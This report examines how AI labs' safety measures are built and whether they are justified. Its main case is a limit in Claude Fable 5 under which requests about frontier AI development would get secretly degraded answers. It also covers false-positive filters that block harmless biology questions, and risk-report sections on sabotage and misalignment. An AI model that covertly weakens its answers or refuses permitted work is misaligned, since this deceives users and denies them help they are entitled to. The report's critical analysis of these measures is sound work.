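# How well a safety measure is built and whether it should exist: judging the choices of AI labs

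## Two questions about any measure, and the documents that might answer them

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. When a lab releases a model, adds a safeguard, restricts some use, changes a policy or pauses its work, it usually describes the step in public, sometimes over several hundred pages. This report calls any step described in this way a *measure*. Readers can ask whether the lab built the measure well, and whether the lab should have adopted it at all.

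Both questions came up after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model had filters for cybersecurity and biology, and a limit on requests for help with frontier AI development, such as designing chips or software infrastructure for training large models. At first Anthropic hid this limit. According to the original wording, reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would weaken the answers, for instance by altering the prompt, without notifying the user. The company expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

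Researchers and developers objected within hours, and much of their anger was about the secrecy, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). The next day Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limit visible. It would now send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user.

Anthropic kept the limit, and objections to having one remained. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, called the change good news but said that dropping this category of refusals entirely would be a lot better. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, had already raised an objection that notifying users could not resolve. He argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging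 others who tried, so the frontier would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the problem was.

Howard would object to the limit even if it worked exactly as Anthropic intends and better engineering eliminated its false alarms. According to Anthropic, the hidden version produced very few false alarms, and the visible one might produce more at first because it has to withstand users probing it.

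### Implementation quality and decision justification

*Implementation quality* is how well a measure does what its designers meant it to do. For a filter, it depends on how many harmful requests get through (false negatives), how many harmless ones it blocks (false positives), and how hard it is for a determined user to trick it (jailbreaking). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, which is a claim about implementation quality. The idea also covers whether a lab follows its own safety policy, or whether a pause in training really stopped the training.

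*Decision justification* is the set of reasons for adopting the measure at all, compared with the alternatives, including doing nothing. The *comparator* is the alternative against which someone judges a measure. In the Fable 5 case, doing nothing would have left in place a written rule that Anthropic did not enforce through the model itself, because its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The company's argument fits this comparator because it wrote that enforcement avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Someone who compares the limit with equal access to the model for every researcher will want a different argument.

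Evidence about a comparator usually has to come from outside the measure. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how a researcher put one question about preparing clinical samples to several models. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, refused it on biosecurity grounds. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, answered it. The colleague who wrote the question, an expert molecular biologist, graded two of those answers at 85%, against 75% for the older Claude Opus 5, and one of the two cost five cents. The refusal looks like a false positive, which counts against the filter's implementation. The open models' answers bear on the decision to have such a filter, since a block at one company withholds less when people can go elsewhere. But a single harmless question is weak evidence, especially about whether the open models would give equally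 good help with something dangerous.

The difference matters to at least three kinds of reader. A regulator who knows only that a safeguard works cannot yet tell whether to require, permit or forbid it. A user whose harmless request is blocked by a filter can report the error, but can argue that the filter shouldn't exist only if the lab has explained its purpose and drawbacks. An employee of the lab may be able to show that a measure meets its specification but have no way to tell whether the lab should keep it once circumstances change.

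### Where labs describe their measures

Critics learned of the hidden limit on Fable 5 from its *system card*, a document that a lab's own staff write and publish with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known faults. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5 evaluations in-house, and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute contributed others. Anthropic publishes a card with each major release. OpenAI also calls its equivalent a system card, while Google calls its version a model card. Anyone may read one, but the Fable 5 card was 319 pages long and covered weapons-related biology, resistance to attack, honesty, coding benchmarks and the possible welfare of the model, so most people who read it closely are likely to be researchers, developers and journalists. A lab can also revise a card after publication. Anthropic rewrote the passage on the AI-development limit two days after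 release and recorded the change in a log at the front, so the original wording now has to come from copies like Willison's.

Unlike a system card, which covers one model, a *risk report* is a lab's periodic assessment of the overall catastrophic risk from its models, taking its safeguards into account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the fullest rules for these reports. Under it, the company publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. The company's subject experts write the draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

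At least 200 employees see the full report, and the public sees a version from which Anthropic may cut material for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or personal privacy. In some circumstances the company must also give outside reviewers a nearly complete copy and ask them to publish their comments. Readers of a system card may also need the risk report, because a lab may describe a measure in one document and give its reasons in another. For the limit on AI-development requests, Anthropic referred readers of the card to its February 2026 risk report.

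Both documents are based on the lab's *frontier safety policy*, its standing rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Typically the lab names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and says what protections must be in place once a model crosses that threshold. For example, in the version of its framework current in late 2025, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that had reached the "High" threshold until the lab had sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

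Anthropic published the earliest such policy in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that twelve companies had one by December 2025. All twelve policies provided for some protections at deployment, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counted twelve companies that had published or updated such documents in 2025. It noted that most risk management of this kind was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write parts of it into law. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

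A lab can revise its frontier safety policy whenever it sees fit, without waiting for a release. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year. Such a policy is partly for the lab's staff, who have to carry it out, and partly for governments and the public, who can hold the lab to it. Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches, anonymously if they prefer.

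Customers are more likely to come across a *safeguards announcement*, a public statement that a lab is introducing or strengthening a protection. Labs publish these as blog posts when the protection takes effect or changes, mainly for the people who will notice the difference. Anthropic's August 2026 post on biology is a full-length example. It begins with what users will experience, then explains why the company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and how the classifiers work (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers). Often the announcement is only a paragraph in the publicity for a new model. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic told customers that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

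Some researchers and regulators would like labs to argue for safety in a more disciplined way, by writing *safety cases*, as other industries already do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It sets out one statement to establish, the *top-level claim*, and shows how the evidence supports it.

### A test for reading them

Comparing documents that differ so much in length and purpose requires a fixed list of things to look for. The list below is this reference's own and follows from the definition of decision justification. A document justifies a decision if a reader can find the following five things in it. The labs did not write with this list in mind, and an economist or a lawyer might well draw up a different one. The examples are for an imaginary filter that blocks advanced biology questions.

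1. **The purpose.** The lab names the harm it wants to prevent, and by whom. "Safety" is too vague, whereas "making it harder for a well-funded group to design a new pathogen" would do.
2. **The alternatives considered, including doing nothing.** The lab might have delayed the model, opened the biology features only to vetted scientists, or released the model unfiltered and watched for misuse.
3. **The expected benefits and who receives them.** The public may face a lower risk of attack. The lab also gains, if the filter lets it start selling the model sooner.
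4. **The costs and risks and who bears them.** Biologists lose a useful tool, and patients may wait longer for whatever the biologists were working on. Some risk remains for everyone if the filter fails.
5. **What would reverse the decision.** The lab might promise to remove the filter if freely available models could do the same work, or to withdraw the model if attackers learned to get round the filter reliably.

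The third and fourth items cover people as well as amounts because a measure can have large total benefits and still burden people who had no say in it. The fifth is there because what a measure is compared against can change even when the measure doesn't. A filter on knowledge that only one company's model can supply should be judged differently a year later, when five other models can supply it.

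A lab passes the test if it states all five items, even briefly, or clearly refers to another public document where it states them. A system card, for example, can refer to a risk report for the reasoning. A lab could pass and still have weighed the items badly or overstated the benefits. If an item is missing, someone who has only the public documents cannot check that part of the decision, but the lab may still have decided carefully. Its staff may have compared the alternatives at length in internal papers, or cut the comparison from the public version because it would have helped an attacker.

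## Whether the two questions can be separated: the conceptual argument

The five-item test assesses a lab's reasons, not how well its measures work. This makes sense only if the reasons can be judged separately from the workmanship. Software engineers, management theorists and judges have each needed some version of this distinction, and all have found it harder to maintain in practice than in theory.

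### Three older versions

Software engineers call the two checks *verification* and *validation*. In verification, the engineer asks "am I building the product right?" In validation, the engineer asks "am I building the right product?" Boehm (1984) gave this usual wording in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, and GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats it. Suppose a payroll program calculates overtime exactly as its specification requires, but the firm that ordered it pays no overtime and needed help with holiday pay. The program passes verification but fails validation. Verification helps to establish that software is of high quality but does not ensure that it is useful, according to an answer drafted in the 1990s for NASA's software-checking facility and reprinted in *the difference between verification and validation*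 (2010).

Boehm's second question is narrower than the question of whether a decision is justified, because the "right" product is the one that meets the customer's needs. A program can meet those needs and still harm other people.

Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, was more interested in objectives. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, began with a thermostat that turns the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees. The thermostat corrects errors without anyone reconsidering the setting, which he called *single-loop learning*. In *double-loop learning*, people also question the objective, such as whether 68 degrees is the right temperature. A later summary, *What is Double-Loop Learning?*, describes the contrast as "doing things right" against "doing the right things", which is almost the same as Boehm's pair.

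Argyris classed both quality control and audits of quality control as single-loop learning. If he was right, a company could add tests, then audits of the tests, and never ask whether the thing being tested should exist. He suggested this happens because people correct an error fairly easily when they can leave the objectives alone and nobody gets into trouble, but find it harder even to identify an error when correcting it would mean re-examining the objectives or embarrassing a department.

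Argyris's example was a large newspaper whose top managers treated each other as rivals. Most of them insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would fix this. Argyris doubted it but helped them get technical advice. A year later some errors were gone, but the harder ones were hidden in the new system, and the managers admitted that their rivalry was no weaker. This example illustrates a mechanism, but it is weak evidence of how common the mechanism is, because it covers one newspaper and comes from a consultant who had predicted the outcome.

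Judges meet the distinction when a government restricts somebody's rights. In the UK they apply a test of *proportionality*, which has four parts:

1. **Legitimate aim.** Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. **Suitability.** Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. **Necessity.** Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without giving up too much of the objective?
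4. **Balance.** Does the measure's likely contribution to the objective outweigh the harm to the people it affects?

The leading statement of the test is in the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury had forbidden everyone in the British financial sector to deal with Bank Mellat, a major Iranian commercial bank, in order to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Five of the nine judges held that the ban was disproportionate. They reasoned that the risk came from banking in general and that comparable banks posed the same risk, so singling out Bank Mellat was arbitrary. The other four would have allowed the Treasury wide latitude and thought it had good reasons for leaving other Iranian banks alone. The ban would have failed the majority's test even if it had stopped every transaction with Bank Mellat.

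In July 2025 the court unanimously confirmed that this was the correct test for a challenge to sanctions, according to Dechert's *UK Supreme Court Sets a High Bar for Challenges to Sanctions Designations*. The test covers much of the same ground as the five-item list: the aim corresponds to the purpose, necessity to the alternatives, and balance to the benefits and costs. But proportionality is a legal limit on governments, and a biologist has no comparable legal right to use a company's model. For AI labs the test is useful only as a pattern of reasoning, one that judges have applied to high-stakes disputes.

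### A machine that passes its audit

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire written as a straight-faced conference paper, illustrates how well built an unjustified system can be. In it, an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, renders elderly people into food. It runs short of volunteers, so it builds an algorithm that searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, then checks their photographs for those who look over 60. Drones collect the people the algorithm selects. Focus groups dislike the idea, and the company calls in researchers to make the system ethical.

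The researchers apply a framework that was prominent at the time, under which an algorithm should be fair, accountable and transparent. To test fairness, they run the system on 900 images and find that it selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but a far smaller share of most other groups, down to 0.7% in one. The company's engineers then collect data on 3,000 more people and add it to the model. The rates now run from about 41% to 57%, which the paper presents as far fairer. The engineers narrowed the gap by raising the rate for every other group, while the rate for white cisgender men stayed at 44.6%.

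For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and anyone who objects can speak to a human operator. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. If the company made a mistake, it will supply another elderly person of equal or greater wholesomeness at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision and the person's score on each, and the company gives up its right to sue outside auditors.

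Late in the paper, the authors raise the objection that their work treats the algorithm's failures as "a question of implementation" and ignores whether killing the elderly might be wrong in principle. On this view, the problem may be that "they're making people into sausage".

A better appeal process would not justify the machine. A defender of the framework could rightly reply that the audit was a bad one, since ten seconds to plead for your life isn't serious accountability. But even if everyone had a year and a lawyer, the appeal would still only establish whether the system had correctly classified them as old and friendless. Boehm's validation would not help either, because the customer is Logan-Nolan Industries and the product meets its needs.

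This invented case proves that a system can do well on all three criteria and still be monstrous, but it cannot show how often real audits overlook whether a system should exist. The case is also unusually easy to judge, because anyone can reject the system's purpose without asking about alternatives. AI labs mostly describe purposes that many people share, such as preventing biological attacks, and critics are more likely to object to a measure's drawbacks or the choice of method.

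The sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that kind of dispute. It applies the joke to language models and to *pluralistic alignment*, the effort to make models reflect the differing values of many communities. An invented firm trains a model to select people for mulching at the rates each community prefers, and the model comes within 0.04 of the preferred rate for every group in the reported results. The firm also has a safety benchmark of 4,000 scenarios. The paper concedes that the benchmark does not measure moral correctness but says it is widely used.

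One satisfied member of the public says that at least people get a say in how the AI decides to kill. The researchers count this as a preference for their product over the "unaligned" one, but they had offered only a choice between two killing systems, with no option to have neither. When critics object, the researchers answer that their system is a Pareto improvement over the baseline, meaning that it is better in some respects and worse in none, and this could be true. In a serious note, Hong and colleagues say they do not think all alignment work is evil. They object that treating the design of values as a technical problem may not be enough if it lets technology do harm.

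### One filter, two comparisons

The choice of baseline can change the verdict on a respectable measure too. Suppose a filter screens a million requests to a model, 10 of which are malicious. If it catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it will on average catch 9.5 malicious requests and block about 5,000 legitimate ones. The lab could instead use a narrower filter that catches 80% and wrongly blocks 0.05%, which would on average catch 8 and block about 500.

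| Comparison | Extra malicious requests caught | Extra legitimate requests blocked | Wrongful blocks per extra catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad filter against no filter | 9.5 | about 5,000 | about 526 |
| Narrow filter against no filter | 8 | about 500 | about 63 |
| Broad filter against narrow filter | 1.5 | about 4,500 | about 3,000 |

The broad filter has the same accuracy in the first and third rows, with a 95% catch rate and a 0.5% wrongful-block rate. But it makes about 526 wrongful blocks per catch compared with no filter, and about 3,000 more wrongful blocks per additional catch compared with the narrow filter.

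Whether that is too much depends on how many wrongful blocks a person would accept to stop one malicious request. Call this number *v*. Someone whose *v* is 1,000 should prefer the broad filter to no filter, because it makes only about 526 wrongful blocks for each malicious request it stops. The same person should prefer the narrow filter to the broad one, because the broad filter makes 3,000 more wrongful blocks for each additional malicious request it stops. Measured in wrongful blocks, the broad filter is worth 9.5 × 1,000 − 5,000 = 4,500 to this person, and the narrow filter is worth 8 × 1,000 − 500 = 7,500. The best choice is no filter if *v* is below about 63, the narrow filter if it is between 63 and 3,000, and the broad filter if it is above 3,000.

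So a lab could truthfully report that its broad filter does more good than harm, and everyone with a *v* between 526 and 3,000 could agree but still think the lab had chosen the wrong filter. Anthropic's August 2026 figure for its biology safeguards, an 85% cut in diverted requests, compares the update with the company's previous filter. That is the right comparison for judging the update, but a reader would need a different one to judge whether Anthropic should filter biology questions at all.

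Other facts can change the verdict even when the filter's accuracy stays the same. If 100 of the million requests were malicious instead of 10, the broad filter would make about 53 wrongful blocks per catch compared with no filter, and about 300 per extra catch compared with the narrow one. If only 10 were malicious, but half of the people behind them could get equally good help from a freely available model, the filter would prevent half as much harm as in the original case. The original figures would then double, to about 1,050 and 6,000 wrongful blocks for each catch that prevented harm. Neither change would show up in a test of the filter on a fixed set of sample requests.

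The arithmetic treats every malicious request as equally dangerous and every wrongful block as equally harmful, which is certainly wrong. One of the 10 malicious requests might come from a competent group with a laboratory and the other nine from bored teenagers. A blocked vaccine researcher loses more than a student who can look the answer up in a textbook. If the 1.5 extra catches are mostly dangerous requests, 3,000 wrongful blocks for each one may be justified. A better calculation would weight the requests by harm, but whoever made it would still have to choose what to compare the filter with.

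### The case against separating them

There is a good argument that the distinction is artificial, because nobody can say whether a lab should have a filter without knowing how good the filter is. Suppose attackers learn to rephrase their requests, and the broad filter now catches 10% of them instead of 95%. It stops one malicious request and blocks about 5,000 legitimate ones. For the person whose *v* is 1,000, the filter was better than nothing and is now worse than nothing, although its purpose, the alternatives and that person's values are unchanged. Good engineering can do the reverse. If the lab kept the 95% catch rate and cut wrongful blocks to 0.001%, the filter would stop 9.5 malicious requests and block about 10 legitimate ones, and most objections about blocked legitimate requests would disappear.

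In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Reed weighed the harm to the people affected against the importance of the objective, but only to the extent that the measure would contribute to achieving it. An ineffective measure is therefore harder to justify. Lord Sumption, who wrote the lead judgment, regarded the four requirements of the legal test as logically separate but thought they would inevitably overlap in practice, because the same facts bear on more than one of them.

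By 1993, software engineers had largely stopped trying to separate verification from validation and did both as a single activity, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes*. A 1982 paper, *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, gives two reasons why a specification rarely stays the same while the software is being built. The available technology may force a change, as when a programmer stores a list in a fixed-size structure and so imposes a length limit that nobody had asked for. Or a programmer may reuse an existing component, find that it has useful extra features, and add them to the specification.

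The line is just as hard to draw for Fable 5's original, hidden limit on AI-development requests, because the secrecy could be seen as part of how Anthropic built the limit or part of what it had decided to do. An engineer might see it as part of the build, since secrecy made the limit harder to probe, but many of the researchers who objected treated it as part of the decision. Even setting a filter's sensitivity, which looks like an engineering task, involves a value judgement. A lab that picks the broad filter over the narrow one is acting as if one more catch were worth at least 3,000 wrongful blocks, even if nobody at the lab has said so.

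People can also ask at several levels whether a measure should exist. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) concerned British sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. All five judges accepted that the aim of the sanctions was important enough to justify limiting rights. They also agreed that the government could detain a yacht whose ultimate owner, Mr Naumenko, was likely to spend the charter income in Russia. They split four to one over whether the government could freeze the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen. The majority accepted that the freeze would send a signal to others associated with the Russian elite. Lord Leggatt found no rational connection between the freeze and the aim, and called it oppressive that Shvidler could not use his own money even to buy food without permission.

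A minister looking at the whole sanctions programme might regard the choice of names as a detail of implementation, but for Shvidler that choice was the entire decision. AI labs' measures are nested in the same way. Someone can ask whether a model should have a particular filter, whether the lab should release the model, and whether the company should build such models at all. A "whether" question at one level becomes a "how" question at the next level up, because the filter is a way of releasing the model safely, and releasing models may be the company's way of paying for its research. Even an excellent justification of the filter will not satisfy a critic who wants the company to stop, but a lab can reasonably complain if it has to defend its existence in every blog post about a filter.

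These arguments rule out a strict separation, in which a lab decides whether to adopt a measure before looking into how well it works. They also show that "was this the right decision?" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the decision and the alternative it is being compared with. But even when both are specified, evidence of a measure's quality does not settle whether to adopt it. Radiation protection, for example, keeps a separate principle of justification.

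Better performance doesn't count in a measure's favour until somebody has settled the measure's purpose. A mulching machine that never missed its target would be worse than one that kept breaking down. Jeremy Howard's objection to the Fable 5 limit, that it would worsen the imbalance of power, has the same structure, though the stakes are far lower. If the limit stopped outside researchers more reliably, he would have more to object to, while Anthropic would count that reliability as a success. They could therefore disagree about the limit even if they agreed on every test result.

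Evidence of quality alone can settle some questions. If a filter catches nothing, the aim of stopping attacks can't justify the legitimate requests it blocks. Evidence of quality can also decide between designs when one is better in every respect. A third filter that caught 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocked only 0.05% of the rest would be better than the other two for anyone who wanted malicious requests stopped and legitimate ones answered. But it would still block about 53 legitimate requests for each malicious one it caught, so someone who would accept only 20 should prefer no filter.

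The judges in *Shvidler* also disagreed about who is qualified to decide. The majority gave ministers wide latitude because the government knows more about foreign policy and national security. Lord Leggatt did not accept that this made the government a better judge of whether its own restriction struck a fair balance between one person and the community. His argument applies fairly well to AI labs. A lab usually knows more than any outsider about how often its filter fails, but that doesn't give it special authority to decide how many biologists it may turn away to stop one attacker, and it has commercial interests in the answer.

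In a safety case for the broad filter, the 95% and 0.5% figures would therefore support some larger claim. To check the decision, a reader would also need the lab's estimates of how many requests are malicious and how many of the people making them could go elsewhere. The reader would also need to know which other filters the lab rejected and how many wrongful blocks it would accept for each malicious request caught.

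## System cards and risk reports: what they argue for

Labs publish their real catch rates and false-alarm rates mainly in system cards and risk reports. These documents are also the obvious places to look for any explanation of why a model should be on the market.

The system card grew out of the *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to publish a short document with every trained model. It would have nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (things that might affect accuracy, such as the age of the people in a photograph), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. One sample card, for a program that detects smiles, gave error rates for men and women and for younger and older people.

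Most of these headings are about how well the model works. "Intended use" roughly matches the first item of the five-item test, the purpose, and a developer could put some of the fourth item, the costs, under "ethical considerations". The format doesn't call for a discussion of alternatives to releasing the model. That was reasonable in 2019, because the card mainly helped other people decide whether a model suited their purposes, and a table of error rates is useful to someone choosing a smile detector. But when a lab releases a model that can break into computers, most of the people at risk are not the ones deciding whether to use it.

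### What the cards give reasons for

The testing sections have become very detailed. In Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, fourteen pages cover whether the model could do AI research. Nine of those describe five examples of it falling short of human researchers, under labels such as "Fabrication" and "Ignored correction". The card also updates Anthropic's latest risk report, with headings on how the new model affects the earlier analysis.

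Anthropic opened the system card for Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 by saying that it was releasing one underlying model in two forms "because of the powerful capabilities of this model", with Fable 5 as the version for general use. This explains why there are two versions, but not why Anthropic released either of them.

OpenAI reasoned similarly when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026), which also opens the model's system card, began by stating that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing every stage. OpenAI wrote that it had therefore made its protections much stronger. Someone could accept this reasoning and still wonder why OpenAI chose stronger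 protections over a longer delay or a release to defenders only.

OpenAI had partly answered this before the launch, when it said in a post that access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities would be more limited. A group of testers would have them first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend them for defensive use. This comes closer to justifying a decision than the opening of the card does, because it names a benefit, the people who would receive it, and an alternative to releasing everything at once. Delay was another option, and in August Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

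A lab can also document a new decision in an old card. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the model. An appendix is a sensible place for the agents' test results, but offering always-on agents is a separate decision from offering Astra, with different alternatives and probably different people harmed by mistakes.

The labs have a good defence for writing cards this way, since a card is a technical record. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislation, says that publication leaves outsiders with "a record" of a model's abilities and of how its developer handles the risks. A card full of test results provides that record. The engineers who run the tests may have no special knowledge of company strategy, and a justification of that strategy in every card would soon become boilerplate.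 But leaving it out is defensible only if the lab explains its strategy elsewhere, as Anthropic does in its risk reports.

### Four pages of benefits

Anthropic piloted the format in October 2025 with a report on misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible". They called it a risk report because they were not arguing for a level of risk fixed in advance.

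The first full version was Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), when Claude Opus 4.6 was the company's most capable model. The main text after the executive summary divides as follows.

| Subject | Pages | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage by AI models | 12–56 | 45 pages |
| Automated research and development | 57–61 | 5 pages |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | 62–78 | 17 pages |
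| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | 79–85 | 7 pages |
| Speeding up other AI developers | 86–87 | about 1 page |
| Benefits of Anthropic's being a leading developer | 87–91 | about 4 pages |
| Risk-benefit determination | 91 | 2 sentences |

The discussion of the four threats takes up 74 pages. Page counts are a crude guide because a good justification can be short, and the five-page section on automated research later drew more outside criticism than its length would suggest.

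Anthropic's policy requires a *risk-benefit determination*, a stated conclusion on whether benefits justify the remaining risks. The determination is two sentences long. In the first, Anthropic says it believes the risks are low for each threat, with the caveat that its effect on the pace of other developers is difficult to analyse. In the second, it says its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do a number of potentially beneficial things. This second sentence starts with "while we believe" but has no main clause, so a qualification may have dropped out. The executive summary has a tidier version of both sentences but omits the caveat about other developers.

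Anthropic groups the beneficial things it can do under three headings. It can put extra effort into especially beneficial uses of AI. It can develop safety practices and make them cheap enough for a competitive company to use, which encourages other labs to copy them and governments to require them. It can also inform the world about AI more credibly than it could as a bystander. The examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, tools for genomics research, widely used methods for checking how models behave, and support for California's AI safety law, SB 53. Anthropic counts only the benefits it adds beyond those of the industry as a whole.

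Anthropic measures risk in a similar way. For each threat, it estimates the *marginal risk*, which is the risk its systems add to that already posed by other developers' systems. It also estimates an "absolute" risk, the level that would result if every developer had models and practices like its own. Both are proper comparisons. The problem is that speeding up other developers falls under neither the benefits nor the four threats, and its effect could be larger than all of them.

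Anthropic names three ways its work might speed up other AI developers. Rivals could train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a practice it calls distillation. They could also learn from leaks or work out its methods by studying its products. Finally, its commercial success could attract investment and increase the supply of computing power. A footnote gives three reasons faster progress might make AI more dangerous, such as leaving less time for safety research and regulation, and three reasons it might make AI safer, such as preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. The company does not say which set of reasons is stronger.

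Continued development passes the test if the benefit of having Anthropic among the leading developers exceeds the expected direct harm from its models plus the expected net harm from speeding up other developers. Anthropic argues at length that the direct harm is small, gives examples of the benefit, and says it doesn't know whether speeding up other developers does harm or good on balance. The verdict would follow if the benefit were large enough to cover the worst plausible harm from speeding them up, but Anthropic doesn't estimate either.

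Here is how the argument in these pages does on the five-item test:

1. **Purpose.** Anthropic states it clearly. It wants to stay among the leaders so that it can do the beneficial things on its list.
2. **Alternatives.** It considers one, no longer being a frontier company, and says this would lose a "hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity". It does not compare its course with slower releases or with narrower access to Opus 4.6.
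3. **Benefits and who receives them.** It names several groups, including nonprofits, policymakers, and more than 10,000 scientists who had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days.
4. **Costs and who bears them.** It covers the four threats and the acceleration of other developers. Everyone would bear these.
5. **What would reverse the decision.** It writes that its position is not something to preserve "at all costs", but gives no level of risk at which it would give that position up.

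So Anthropic does fairly well on three items and poorly on two if the decision under review is whether the company should be at the frontier at all. The argument is much weaker as a defence of releasing Opus 4.6 in particular, since Anthropic could, for example, have offered nonprofits a discount on the previous model.

The comparison also uses different criteria for benefits and costs. It counts a discount for charities as a benefit, but only catastrophes as costs. Anthropic says it cares about other harms, including job losses and dangers to children, and deals with them elsewhere. Leaving them out does not necessarily tilt the result in Anthropic's favour, because the comparison also omits Claude's ordinary usefulness to paying customers, which may well be the largest benefit. But "societal cost-benefit test" is a generous name for a comparison that omits most everyday effects on both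 sides.

Anthropic's February report gives a general motive for the limit on AI-development requests in the Fable 5 card, but does not compare the limit with leaving those requests alone. In the report, Anthropic worries about accelerating other developers and admits that acceleration might be good or bad on balance. It lists three routes by which it might accelerate them, but omits the one the limit blocks, which is customers using Claude to build rival models. That route was on the list in August, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

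### Sixteen answers

The determination depends on the risks being low, so it can be no more secure than the evidence that they are. METR, the testing organisation, reviewed the five pages on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific work. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in general. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

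The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability of less than 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that a person who chose it could have meant anything from 0% to 50%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%. Staff could also tell from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and one table contained questions about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

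Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted those five for clarification and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, and METR's original review called it a significant issue that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR had no evidence that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form.

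METR's other main objection was to the reasoning, because AI progress could speed up enormously without a model ever passing Anthropic's test of full automation. The model might do all the engineering and run all the experiments while humans choose the direction of the research.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a scientific field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. The conclusion about risk was therefore probably right, but Anthropic used it to justify continuing without establishing it in the report.

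The review also shows that public documents leave out relevant evidence. Anthropic gave METR a supplementary document and answered questions, and METR thought some of this private material was meaningful further evidence that the risk was low. But METR examined claims about risk, so readers can't learn from its review whether Anthropic has equally good private material on benefits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it did not, and it made no redactions.

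### After the ratings went up

In February Anthropic wrote that if risks rose, the benefits section might become "more load-bearing" and the company might discuss benefits in more detail. It had reason to do so by 14 August, when it published a 186-page second report in which three of the four summary ratings had changed.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage or other misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
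| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
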